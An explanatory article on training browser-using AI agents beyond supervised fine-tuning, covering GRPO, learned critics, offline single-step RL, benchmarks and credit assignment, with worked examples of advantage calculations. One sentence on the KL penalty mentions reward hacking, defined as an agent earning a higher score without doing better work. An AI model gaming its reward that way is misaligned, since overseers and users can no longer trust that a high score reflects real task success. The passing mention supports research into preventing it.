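# Post-training web agents beyond supervised fine-tuning

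## What post-training a web agent means

A web agent is a language model that operates a browser to carry out a task for a user. It reads web pages as text or screenshots and takes actions such as clicking, typing, scrolling and going back. The model gets most of its knowledge from pre-training, in which it learns to predict the next word across huge collections of text. Post-training is all the training after that, and it shapes how the model behaves.

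The simplest kind of post-training for web agents is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce recorded demonstrations of a person or another program using websites. Much recent work goes beyond SFT, using methods such as reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the agent attempts tasks itself, a person or program scores the results, and training makes the actions that led to high scores more likely.

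### The browser loop

Suppose a user asks a web agent to book a refundable double room in Lisbon for 14 to 16 May, under €150 a night. The software around the model, called the harness, opens a travel site and passes the model the request and the current page. The model writes a line or two of reasoning (the destination box is empty, so fill it in) and then an action, such as typing "Lisbon" into that box. The harness executes the action and sends the model the updated page. Over perhaps twenty rounds, the agent sets the dates, runs the search, filters for free cancellation, opens a hotel, checks the terms, enters the guest's details and confirms. Then it stops and sends a final answer with the price and booking reference. The full record of the session, from start page to answer, is called a trajectory.

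*WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this loop. At step $t$ the model receives a context $c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t, I)$, where each $o$ is an observation of a page, each $a$ is an action and $I$ is the instruction. The model returns the next action $a_t$, which consists of a thought in ordinary language and a command, and the browser returns $o_{t+1}$. In the *WebArena* test environment (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023), a button can appear to the model as the text "[1582] Add to Cart", and the agent presses it with the command "click [1582]". The *MolmoWeb* agent (Gupta, Wolters and colleagues, 2026) works from screenshots alone, so it has to give the coordinates of the spot to click.

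Researchers usually treat this setup as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of acting step by step without seeing everything. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu et al., 2026), a survey of agents that use graphical interfaces, defines the process with eight parts. $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states the site can be in, including everything on the server that no page displays. $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of possible actions, and $\mathcal{O}$ is the set of possible observations. The transition function $\mathcal{T}$ gives the probability of each next state after an action, and $\mathcal{Z}$ determines what the agent sees of that state. $\mathcal{R}$ is the reward, typically 1 for a completed task and 0 for everything else, $\gamma$ discounts later rewards, and $H$ is the maximum number of steps. The model is the policy, $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$, which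 gives each possible next action a probability based on the history $h_t$. Training adjusts the model's weights, $\theta$.

Because the environment is only partially observable, the right action can depend on what happened several pages ago. A payment form, for example, can look exactly the same whether or not the room in the basket is refundable. Drouin, Gasse and colleagues (2024) point out in *WorkArena* that their browser environment reports only the current view of the page, which leaves memory to the agent's designers. The agent built by He and colleagues kept the three most recent page observations and every earlier thought and action, while Gupta and colleagues supplied one screenshot and the last ten actions. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *OpenWebRL* that the current screenshot was enough for strong performance when the context also held all the agent's earlier reasoning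 and a short text report on what each action had changed.

The transitions differ too. On WebArena's self-hosted sites, the same action in the same state always leads to the same result, but on live sites, network delays and pages that load piece by piece make the result partly random. An agent can therefore take the right action and still end up in an unexpected state.

### What imitation teaches, and where it stops

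SFT cuts each demonstration into steps and treats every step as a training example. Write $y_t$ for the demonstrator's reasoning and action at step $t$, and $\mathcal{D}$ for the collection of demonstrations. Training then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[-\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid h_t)\right],$$

which is the browsing version of the general loss in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 survey by Jiang, Zhang and colleagues. If the model already gives the demonstrated response a probability of 0.9, that step adds about 0.1 to the loss. At a probability of 0.05 it adds about 3. Yang and colleagues, like most who train agents over many turns, apply the loss only to the agent's own words and mask out the pages, so that the model learns to respond to websites and not to predict their text. An older name for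 the method is behaviour cloning.

Cloning goes wrong when the agent leaves the demonstrated path. Suppose it selects 14 June in the hotel site's calendar instead of 14 May. Every later page shows June prices and availability. The demonstrators picked May, so no demonstration shows how to get back from a page of June results. *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration* (Liu, Guu and colleagues, 2018) argued early on that demonstrations cover a small slice of the states a website can be in, and that a single mistake can ruin the whole sequence.

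Hu and colleagues credit Ross and others (2011) with a bound on the damage. If the agent errs with probability $\epsilon$ at each step, the expected number of errors over $H$ steps grows in proportion to $H\epsilon$. But if one error spoils all the steps after it, the expected number of wrong steps can grow in proportion to $H^2\epsilon$. With a 2% error rate and 20 steps, an agent would get 0.4 steps wrong on average if its errors were independent, and up to 4.2 if it could never recover. The higher figure is a worst case, because websites have back buttons and an agent that notices the wrong month can fix it. However, clean demonstrations contain few examples of noticing a mistake.

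Agents do behave as this account predicts. Liu and colleagues trained an agent to imitate ten demonstrations per task, then continued with RL. On a task with many checkboxes, the agent tended to press "Submit" before ticking all the required ones, probably because every demonstration contained that click while the boxes varied. It also got stuck ticking and unticking the same box. Its success rate on the task was 0%, against 84% for a method that used the demonstrations only to narrow the agent's exploration. Eight years later, Gupta and colleagues saw similar behaviour in MolmoWeb, which was trained on several orders of magnitude more data. When it always took its most probable action, it would click the same spot or keep scrolling after earlier attempts had failed. Choosing actions with some randomness raised its success on WebVoyager's live-site tasks from 61.4% to 68.5%.

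Cloning demonstrations with poor coverage can make an agent loop or stop early, but this is evidently not the only cause. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 102 failed runs by GPT-5.5, a general-purpose OpenAI model that was not trained on those tasks in the study. Scrolling loops and premature answers were among the most frequent failures.

Another weakness is that the SFT loss doesn't reflect which actions mattered. It treats closing the cookie banner and choosing the free-cancellation rate alike, as steps to reproduce, although only the choice of rate decides whether the user gets a refundable room. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *RMSWeb* that routine states dominate full collections of trajectories, so much of the training effort goes into steps like closing cookie banners. The loss also takes no account of alternatives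 to the demonstration. Jiang and colleagues show that its gradient matches that of RL with an implied reward that is positive only when the model reproduces the demonstrated response exactly, so an equally good route to the same hotel room earns no reward.

A model trained by imitation also picks up the demonstrator's habits and limits. Gupta and colleagues trained a model on 2,700 human trajectories and another on 2,700 machine-generated ones for the same tasks. The first scored 35.4% on WebVoyager and the second 53.0%. They suspect that people take detours on unfamiliar sites and that the model copies them. The finished 8-billion-parameter MolmoWeb still scored 78.2%, below the 85.6% of the text-reading Gemini agent that produced much of its data, although that agent is presumably much larger and doesn't have to aim clicks at pixels. Adding data helps slowly. With an earlier version of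 the dataset, training on all of the data gave 68.5% on WebVoyager, compared with 63.2% for a tenth of it.

Another MolmoWeb result explains why researchers expect more from the later stages. The agent succeeded at least once on 94.7% of WebVoyager tasks when given four attempts at each, compared with 78.2% when given one. So the policy can already complete many of the tasks it fails on a single attempt, but not reliably. Gupta and colleagues suggest using RL to close that gap.

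### The stages of training

| Stage | Data | Learning signal | What training optimises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Very large collections of text, often with images | The next word or word fragment | Probability of the text as written |
| SFT | Demonstrations: instructions, pages, reasoning, actions | The demonstrator's response at each step | Probability of that response |
| Preference optimisation | Pairs of behaviours in the same situation | Which of the two is better | Probability of the better behaviour relative to the worse |
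| RL | Tasks, a working browser and a way to score results | A score, often only at the end of the session | Expected score of the agent's own attempts |

In the hotel example, SFT needs someone to book a room while the harness records it. Preference optimisation needs two attempts, say one that checked the cancellation terms and one that did not, and a label marking which is better. RL needs neither, but it needs a site where the agent can safely try to book rooms and a way to check whether the booking is right.

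The usual RL objective has two parts:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[R(\tau)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\!\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right).$$

The expectation runs over trajectories $\tau$ that the agent itself produces, which is the main difference from the SFT loss. If the agent tends to land on June result pages, its training data includes those pages. $R(\tau)$ is the score. The remaining term penalises moving away from a reference model, typically the SFT model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* that the penalty guards against reward hacking, meaning a higher score without better work, and against a decline in the model's fluency. A single score at the end does not show which of twenty actions earned it. Group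 relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular RL method for web agents, compares several attempts at the same task.

RL also depends on the agent succeeding now and then. Clay and colleagues tested this with a toy task in which a model earned a reward only for producing one exact film quotation. A model that initially produced it about 3.5% of the time learned to do so reliably after a slow start, but a smaller model that began at about 0.5% never did. An agent that never reaches the hotel's confirmation page has the same problem, which is the main reason for a warm start, a supervised stage before RL. However, Clay and colleagues found that RL could teach behaviour the model almost never showed at first if the model earned partial credit for getting closer to the target.

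Some training methods don't fit into a single row of the table. In on-policy distillation, a student model acts and a teacher model supplies a target for every token the student writes. This signal is as detailed as in SFT, but it applies to situations that result from the student's own actions. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), which describes a general agent small enough to run on a personal device, places this step between SFT and RL.

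### Post-training and task-specific fine-tuning

Post-training and task-specific fine-tuning both change an existing model, but they differ in how broad their purpose is. Post-training includes all training after pre-training that shapes behaviour. Task-specific fine-tuning is the narrowest form of it and adapts a model to one task, site or dataset. The literature does not consistently separate the two terms by the kind of signal the model learns from, and task-specific fine-tuning may use demonstrations, preferences or rewards.

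MolmoWeb shows why the training signal alone is not enough to classify a training method. Gupta and colleagues trained the model in a single supervised stage on about 278,000 trajectories from some 2,600 web domains, mixed with millions of examples of reading screenshots and locating things on them. They call this supervised fine-tuning, while Yang and colleagues call it "supervised post-training". Both labels are right because the signal is imitation and the purpose is general browsing. The training is not task-specific, except perhaps in that some of its tasks came from the websites that the benchmarks use.

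The reverse case is RL for a single website. *WorkForceAgent-R1* (2025) applies RL to an agent for ServiceNow, a platform that companies use to manage internal requests and records. *WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) uses imitation and RL to train agents to buy products in one simulated shop. Neither is general post-training, despite the use of RL and the amount of material, because the ServiceNow benchmark's 19,912 task instances all concern one platform and WebShop's 12,087 instructions all concern one shop. *Grounded Language Agent for Product Search via Intelligent Web Interactions* (2024) describes a later agent for the same shop that can train with or without human demonstrations, but this choice changes only the training signal, not the range of websites covered.

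Narrow training can still have wider effects. Yao and colleagues took agents trained in a simulated shop, ran them on Amazon and eBay, and got results similar to those in the simulation. Breadth therefore describes only what the training covers, and how well the skill transfers to other sites has to be measured separately.

In OpenWebRL, Yang and colleagues gave a 4-billion-parameter model a small warm start, then trained it by RL on about 2,200 tasks across a varied range of live websites. They selected these from 292,000 candidates, removing near-duplicates, unstable sites and anything that overlapped with the evaluation benchmarks. This counts as post-training under any author's definition. The project used far fewer tasks than the single-shop and single-platform projects, but its purpose was much broader.

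Even so, training that is broad across websites can be quite narrow relative to everything else the model could do before. To a company building a general assistant, a model trained only for browsing is already a specialist. The SFT stage of *Muse Glimmer 30B* covers mathematics, coding and general instructions as well as tool use. *Cowork-Gym* (2026), on training agents for office work, warns that adapting a model directly to agent tasks can weaken its other abilities, and tests distillation as a less damaging alternative.

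Usage in the wider field is also inconsistent. Feng, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents*, count SFT, preference alignment and RL all as post-training, and *Work Agents* (2026) includes learning from both demonstrations and execution rewards. Clay and colleagues contrast SFT with "RL post-training", while Jiang and colleagues instead write of "task-specific post-training" and "RL fine-tuning". When a paper credits its gains to post-training, readers can conclude very little until they know which sites the training covered and what the model learned from.

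### The benchmarks

Researchers test these agents on a handful of shared benchmarks. The oldest still in common use is MiniWoB++, which Liu and colleagues created in 2018 by adding longer tasks, shifting layouts and reworded instructions to an earlier set of miniature web pages. A typical task is to tick certain boxes or handle a message in a tiny inbox, and a program checks at the end whether the agent succeeded.

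WebShop is a simulated store with 1.18 million real products and written instructions for what to buy. Its reward, from 0 to 1, depends on how many of the requested attributes, options and price limits the purchase meets, and only a 1 counts as success. WorkArena has 33 kinds of task on ServiceNow, such as filtering lists, filling in forms and ordering equipment. Programs check the results by inspecting the page, the answer or the database. *WorkArena++* (2024), which added two harder levels, calls the original tasks trivial for humans.

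WebArena has 812 tasks on self-hosted, working websites, including a shop, a discussion forum, a code-hosting service and a store's management pages. Programs check the final answer or the resulting state of the site. In the original study, people completed about 78% of the tasks. *VisualAgentBench* (2024) introduced WebArena-Lite, a 165-task subset that excludes tasks spanning several sites and includes 30 tasks repaired by hand. It also comes with 1,186 training examples, which makes it convenient for testing training methods.

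The remaining three use live websites. WebVoyager, which shares its name with the agent of He and colleagues, has 643 tasks on 15 popular sites, including Amazon, Booking and Google Flights. A model judges whether the agent succeeded from the screenshots and the answer. Many teams drop some tasks because tasks expire and sites block automated visitors. *Back to Basics* (2026), for example, reports results on 536.

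Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) introduced Online-Mind2Web in *An Illusion of Progress?*, partly because they considered WebVoyager too easy. Online-Mind2Web has 300 tasks across 136 websites, and they grade difficulty by the number of steps a person needs. Their judge model first lists a task's requirements and then picks out the relevant screenshots. DeepShop (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has 150 shopping requests in five product categories, which combine product attributes, search filters and a sorting preference. GPT-4o judges each of these parts separately, and the agent succeeds only if it meets every one that the request contains.

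## Reinforcement learning over whole browsing sessions

The benchmarks above mark each session as a success or a failure, and reinforcement learning can train on the same kind of mark. The hard part is using one mark at the end of a session to adjust the probabilities of the thousands of tokens (words and word fragments) that the agent wrote.

### From a score to an update

The starting point is the policy gradient. Write $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}[R(\tau)]$ for the agent's average score. The probability of any one trajectory is a long product. Some of its factors are the probabilities that the model gave to its own responses, and the rest are the probabilities that the websites would react as they did. Changing the model's weights changes only the model's factors, so the websites' factors drop out of the gradient:

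$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[R(\tau) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid h_t)\right].$$

RL can therefore work on a hotel site whose code nobody in the project has seen. Training only requires running sessions, scoring them and shifting the probability of each response in proportion to the score. The sum on the right is the same as in SFT, except that the agent wrote the responses itself.

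When the score is 1 for success and 0 for failure, failed sessions drop out of the policy gradient, leaving SFT on the agent's own successes. Researchers call this filtered behaviour cloning when the agent repeatedly attempts tasks and trains on the sessions that succeed. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Proposer-Agent-Evaluator (PAE)*, chose it as the simplest option because their scores were 0 or 1 and running thousands of browsers was already complicated. Their agent imitated every thought and action in its successful sessions. Bai, Taymanov and colleagues (2026), in *WebGym*, used the same rule and explained its equivalence to the policy gradient. Training this way raised an 8-billion-parameter model's success rate from 26.2% to 42.9% on websites absent from training.

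Filtered cloning doesn't directly penalize mistakes. If the agent keeps confirming bookings without reading the cancellation terms, that habit becomes rarer only as training makes the alternatives more common. The agent also learns to copy any useless steps in the successful sessions. Bai and colleagues dealt with some of these by hand, dropping any step that left the screenshot unchanged, which made training markedly more efficient. They expected learning from failures to help further, but trained only on successes because that was more stable.

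In OpenWebRL, Yang and colleagues found that filtered cloning was unstable. Starting from the same SFT model, they compared it with GRPO, which also learns from failures. The cloned agent did well on its training tasks at first, but its success rate on Online-Mind2Web fell steadily to below 30%, while the GRPO agent's rose above 50%. The GRPO run also filtered its training tasks and the cloning run didn't, so the gap may not come entirely from the training method. The decline still conflicts with WebGym's steady gains, possibly because WebGym drew on about 292,000 tasks and OpenWebRL on 2,200, which gave the cloned agent much less variety in the sessions it learned to copy.

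### Comparing attempts at the same task

To learn from failures, the trainer subtracts a baseline $b$ from the score, so each session is weighted by $R(\tau) - b$, called the advantage. As long as $b$ doesn't depend on what the agent did, subtracting it leaves the average gradient unchanged, because the probabilities of all possible sessions sum to one. It does change how noisy the gradient is, and it gives failures a negative weight. If the agent succeeds at a task 90% of the time and $b = 0.9$, a success gets a weight of 0.1 and a failure gets −0.9.

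GRPO estimates the baseline by running the same task several times. *WebAgent-R1* (Wei, Yao and colleagues, 2025) extended it from single answers to browsing sessions. Yang and colleagues adapted that version to agents that work from screenshots.

Take the Lisbon hotel task again. The current policy attempts it $G$ times, each time in a separate browser that opens on the same page. A judge or a program then gives each attempt a score $R_i$. The trainer computes the group's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and from these the advantage of each attempt:

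$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma + \varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose there are eight attempts and two of them book the right room. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each success gets $0.75 / 0.433 \approx +1.73$ and each failure gets $-0.25 / 0.433 \approx -0.58$.

| Successes out of 8 | Mean score | Standard deviation | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
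|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

A rare success therefore counts for a lot, and so does a rare failure. (Some implementations use the sample standard deviation, which divides by seven instead of eight and gives +1.62 and −0.54 in the worked example.)

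Next, the trainer copies $A_i$ to every token that the agent wrote in attempt $i$, from the first line of reasoning to the final answer. It masks out the text of the pages, as in SFT. Let $\rho_{i,t,k}$ be the probability that the model now gives to token $k$ of response $t$, divided by the probability it gave that token during the session. Training then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t}\frac{1}{|y_{i,t}|}\sum_{k}\min\Big(\rho_{i,t,k}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t,k},\, 1-\epsilon_{\text{low}},\, 1+\epsilon_{\text{high}})\,A_i\Big).$$

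Before the first update every ratio is 1, and the gradient is the policy gradient with $A_i$ in place of the raw score, averaged over the tokens of each response. After that, clipping limits how far the updates can push each token's probability. Yang and colleagues set $\epsilon_{\text{low}}$ to 0.2 and $\epsilon_{\text{high}}$ to 0.28. If a token started with a probability of 0.10, the objective stops encouraging increases above 0.128 when the session succeeded, and decreases below 0.08 when it failed. The wider upper limit lets the probability of unlikely actions rise slightly more.

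Browsing is slow, so updating the model several times on the same sessions saves time. Each update moves the model further from the version that produced the data, and clipping limits the damage this causes. Yang and colleagues tried one, two and three passes over each batch, and two worked best. With one pass, the agent learned slowly and ended up worse. With three, the training score stayed high, but success on the evaluation tasks peaked early and then fell, so clipping did not fully prevent the damage. Data from an older version of the model can also lack situations the current one needs to learn from. In an example from Wei and colleagues, an agent that has learned to log out of an account also needs to learn to log back in, but sessions recorded by an earlier version that never logged out include no examples of this.

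### Uniform groups and long sessions

When all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every score equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The agent learns nothing from the group, even though the group took as much browsing as any other. On live sites, all eight attempts may fail only because the site blocked the browser.

Yang and colleagues discard these groups and keep sampling until they have 48 mixed groups of five attempts. When they left uniform groups in, the amount of usable data varied between updates, and both the training score and the evaluation results became less stable and improved more slowly. Discarding also automatically matches training to the agent's current ability, since it leaves only tasks that the agent can sometimes do. However, it wastes browsing sessions. The team collected about 54,000 but used at most 33,600 of them, in 140 updates of 240 sessions each.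 Tasks that the agent never completes also stay outside training until an attempt happens to succeed.

Wei and colleagues used a somewhat different loss, with the same clipping limit in both directions and a penalty for moving away from a reference model. It also divides each session's contribution by the number of steps. If finding a flight's departure time takes five steps and booking a hotel takes twenty, each step has a weight of 1/5 in the first session and 1/20 in the second, so each booking decision counts a quarter as much. Each step in a long failure, such as a scrolling loop, is also penalized less. Yang and colleagues dropped the division because it weakens learning on tasks that need more steps. They based this on the formula and didn't test the change separately, and Wei and colleagues got large gains with the division in place.

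### The credit problem

Suppose one of the six failed hotel attempts sets the right dates, filters for free cancellation and then picks a non-refundable rate on the last page. GRPO gives every token in that session an advantage of −0.58, so the update makes the right dates less likely along with the wrong rate. The credit assignment problem is working out which actions led to the final score.

Repeating the task solves part of this problem. If all eight attempts set the dates in the same way on the same page, the pushes on that action add up to $2 \times 1.73 - 6 \times 0.58$, which is zero apart from rounding. An action that appears in both successes and in three of the failures nets about +1.73. The update therefore concentrates on the points where good and bad attempts differ, as it should. But if only two attempts open the cancellation terms, and both fail later because the site times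 out, reading the terms nets about −1.15 and the agent learns to read them less. This can easily happen with five or eight attempts at a task, and only a large number of similar tasks will average it out.

Longer sessions make this worse. Hu and colleagues describe graphical-interface tasks that run for 50 to 200 steps and receive a single score at the end. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that RL methods developed for single-answer tasks assume the reward follows directly from the response, which is not the case in browsing. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2024) noted in *WebRL* that, as a result, a correct step in a session that later goes wrong looks like a bad step, which makes old failures hard to reuse as training data.

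Many agents also fail in the middle of a session. *A Subgoal-driven RL Framework for Improving Long-Horizon Web Agents* (Wang, Gooding and colleagues, 2026) used an automated classifier to sort failures on all 812 WebArena tasks. Getting stuck midway, usually in a loop of unproductive actions, accounted for 42–49% of failures. This held for untrained models, their SFT versions and Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents that get stuck this way have often done much of the task correctly, but whole-session scoring gives them no credit for it.

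### Session length and memory in OpenWebRL

OpenWebRL scores whole sessions despite the noise. Yang and colleagues focus on the parts of training outside the algorithm, and they measure how much each part matters with ablations, changing one part and retraining. Their full recipe trains for 90 iterations with a limit of 15 steps per session, then for 50 more with a limit of 30. The table shows the change in success rate in percentage points. The session-length rows compare each variant with the full recipe, while the context rows compare each variant with a version trained only with the 15-step limit.

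| Variant | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | DeepShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-step sessions only | −3.5 | −6.3 | −6.7 |
| 15-step sessions only | −4.0 | −2.0 | −0.7 |
| 30-step sessions only | −7.4 | −1.6 | −0.7 |
| Two recent screenshots instead of one | −1.9 | +0.3 | −4.0 |
| No text feedback after actions | −5.2 | −8.0 | −6.6 |
| No earlier reasoning in the context | −14.6 | −23.7 | −8.6 |

A limit of 10 steps hurts most on Online-Mind2Web and DeepShop, where tasks are longer. A much larger model averaged about 11.5 and 14.2 steps there, against 8.0 on WebVoyager. An agent trained under a 10-step limit rarely finishes a long task, so it rarely gets a reward for one. Starting with a limit of 30 steps did worst on WebVoyager, the benchmark with the shortest tasks. Yang and colleagues think a medium limit steadies early exploration. That fits the credit problem, since an unskilled agent allowed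 30 steps produces long sessions in which one score covers many irrelevant actions. However, some of the full recipe's lead over the 15-step variant may come from the extra training, and on DeepShop's 150 tasks a difference of 0.7 points is a single task.

The text feedback might report that a click opened no new page, that the page was already scrolled to the bottom, or that a field contains something other than what the agent typed. A screenshot often doesn't show these things. Without the feedback, the model may be unable to tell a click that worked from one that silently failed, in which case RL can only teach it a compromise between moving on and trying again.

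The agent's earlier reasoning matters most by a wide margin. With one screenshot in the context, the agent's own notes are its main record of what it has seen and tried. An agent that wrote down the prices of three hotels would have to look them up again if those notes were deleted. Adding a second screenshot brought no consistent gain and increased training compute from about 240 to 400 GPU hours.

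These last effects may be overstated. Every variant started from the same SFT model, which had learned from examples that included both the feedback and the earlier reasoning. Removing either one also forces the model to work in an unfamiliar format, which probably accounts for part of the drop. A fairer test would repeat the warm start for each variant.

### Learned value functions

Another approach to the credit problem is to estimate, at every step, how likely the agent is to succeed from there. A second model, called a value function or critic, makes this estimate. In *WebRL* the critic reads the instruction, the current page and the previous actions, and learns from the final outcomes of past sessions. Write $V(s_t)$ for its estimate at step $t$, $r_t$ for the reward at that step, and $R$ for the final score. Since $r_t$ is zero until the last step, the advantage of an action comes from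 two comparisons:

$$A_t = \lambda\big(r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\big) + (1-\lambda)\big(R - V(s_t)\big).$$

The term multiplied by $\lambda$ measures whether the action improved the agent's prospects, and it depends heavily on the critic's accuracy. The term multiplied by $1-\lambda$ measures whether the session ended better than expected. It depends less on the critic but is affected by chance in all the later steps. Qi and colleagues weight the two terms equally.

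If setting the right dates in the failed hotel session raises the critic's estimate from 0.3 to 0.5, the advantage is $0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times (-0.3) = -0.05$, so training barely changes the probability of that action. If picking the non-refundable rate lowers the estimate from 0.6 to 0.1, the advantage is $0.5 \times (-0.5) + 0.5 \times (-0.6) = -0.55$. GRPO would have given both actions the same advantage.

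WebRL also updates the policy differently. If the objective rewards success and penalises distance from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, there is a formula for the best policy: it multiplies the reference probability of each action by $e^{A/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Qi and colleagues train the model to match this target by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s, I)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s, I)} - A\right)^2\right].$$

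With $\beta = 1$, the target probability is 58% of its earlier value for picking the wrong rate and 95% for setting the dates. A larger $\beta$ brings both percentages closer to 100%. The reference is the policy from the previous phase of training. WebRL moves on to new tasks in each phase, and without this reference the policy could get worse at the old ones.

The same loss works on sessions from older versions of the agent, so WebRL keeps past successes and adds them to the training data. It reuses only actions whose average token probability under the current model is between 0.5 and 0.95, which excludes those the model already takes almost automatically and those it is still very unlikely to take. Qi and colleagues found that a stronger penalty worked better when the training data included old sessions.

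ByteDance's *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a larger system of this type, for an agent that operates desktops and phones as well as browsers. It uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the older method from which GRPO took its clipping rule, with a critic in place of the group average. A new critic's estimates are close to guesses and would push the policy in the wrong direction when they are bad, so the team trains the critic before RL begins. The team also adapts how advantages are calculated to suit long sessions. The agent scored 88.2% on Online-Mind2Web, but many other parts of the system contributed to that score, so it is little evidence of how much the critic helped. The report still lists credit assignment over long sequences among the field's open problems.

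The published comparisons don't make clear whether a critic beats a group average. Wei and colleagues list results for Llama 3.1 8B on WebArena-Lite. Plain SFT reached 20.6%, filtered cloning 23.0%, and DigiRL, an earlier method with a critic first developed for phones, 30.3%. WebRL reached 42.4% and their own multi-turn GRPO 44.8%, which is 70 and 74 of the benchmark's 165 tasks. The training conditions also differed, since WebRL generated its own tasks and relied on a trained judge, while the GRPO agent used WebArena's checking programs. The results do support the conclusion that both approaches work far better than imitating successes alone.

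Wang and colleagues added a critic that estimates progress through a list of subgoals, so the agent gets some credit before the session ends. Their agent, built on a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, reached 43.0% on WebArena-Lite. They reported 38.8% for WebRL, a difference of seven tasks, but Qi and colleagues reported 42.4% for WebRL, which reduces the difference to one task.

### Offline training on single steps

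A more drastic solution is to score individual turns instead of whole sessions. *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure* (2025) describes a version of PPO that treats each turn as a separate training example with its own reward, though that reward can still come from the end of the session. In RMSWeb, Liu and colleagues go further and run RL without a browser. They store a set of situations, let the model propose an action in each, and compare it with an action known to have worked. This is offline RL, because the agent never sees the consequences of the actions it proposes.

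Much of the method's effect comes from how it chooses situations to train on. It takes two runs at the same task, one that succeeded and one that failed or took a detour, and searches backwards for the last point where the pages were comparable but the actions differed. In one pair, both runs had reached a search engine that was blocking them. The successful run went directly to the official website, while the other submitted another search. Only the page and action from the successful run enter the training set. This produced about 4,500 critical states, compared with more than 150,000 steps in the SFT data.

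At each state, the model proposes eight actions. An action scores 1.0 if it matches the known action exactly, 0.7 if it matches in all essential details, 0.3 if it is the right type but gets a key detail wrong (such as clicking the wrong button), and 0 otherwise. The trainer then computes each action's advantage relative to the group of eight, as in GRPO.

Graded scores create a new problem, because training can strongly encourage a mistake that is merely the best action in a bad group. Suppose seven proposals score 0 and an eighth, which clicks the wrong button, scores 0.3. With the sample standard deviation that Liu and colleagues use, the wrong click's advantage is about +2.5. RMSWeb therefore accepts a group only if its scores have a standard deviation of at least 0.10 and its best score is at least 0.55. For rejected groups, training falls back on a lightly weighted form of SFT, which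 raises the probability of the known action. This lets the model learn even from states it never gets right, whereas OpenWebRL discards groups in which every attempt fails.

Liu and colleagues tested the resulting models on WebVoyager, Online-Mind2Web and WebTailBench, a set of 609 more complex tasks on live websites. Compared with SFT alone, RL added 3.7, 7.0 and 2.4 points respectively for the 8-billion-parameter model, and 1.2, 2.0 and 7.7 points for the 32-billion-parameter model. Each figure is an average over three evaluations, so the smaller gains are more believable than single-run results, though not certain.

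Ablations on the smaller model suggest that RL on single steps doesn't help by default and that the gains depend heavily on the details of the method. When the team ran RL on all the collected steps instead of only the critical ones, the model scored 5.7 points lower on Online-Mind2Web, which erased most of the gain, and ended up 2.4 points below the initial SFT model on WebTailBench. Removing the supervised fallback lowered the Online-Mind2Web score by 5.9 points. A more standard version of GRPO on the same critical states, without the fallback or the minimum for the best score, also finished slightly below SFT on WebTailBench.

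RMSWeb and OpenWebRL also differ in whether they penalize moving away from the reference model. Yang and colleagues left this penalty out, but Liu and colleagues needed a small one because without it the model grew more confident much faster than it improved, and its score sometimes fell. With the penalty, the average log-probability of the correct action rose from −0.59 to −0.37 during training, while that of the wrong action barely moved. In these states, the wrong action was initially more probable than the correct one, but by the end the correct one was slightly more probable.

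RMSWeb avoids the credit problem by assuming that the right action is already known, which is also its main limitation. As Liu and colleagues acknowledge, the reward is a proxy for success and can't account for valid routes that differ from the recorded one. If the recorded run filtered hotels by cancellation policy and the agent proposes sorting by price first, the agent loses points for a reasonable choice. Whole-session training would reward either route as long as the booking was right.

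On Online-Mind2Web, RMSWeb's smaller model scored 66.4% and OpenWebRL's main model scored 67.0%, but the scores aren't directly comparable because the projects used different base models, harnesses and judges. OpenWebRL needed tens of thousands of live sessions, while RMSWeb needed successful runs to copy from, which GPT-5.1 supplied. A team that can't run a half-trained agent on real websites can still use RMSWeb's method, but only for tasks that a person or another agent has already completed.

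## How the reward is decided

Whole-session RL requires a score for every attempt, and people can't watch tens of thousands of browsing sessions. A program or another model therefore has to check, for example, whether the agent booked the right hotel room, and training reinforces whatever passes the check.

### Programs that check the result

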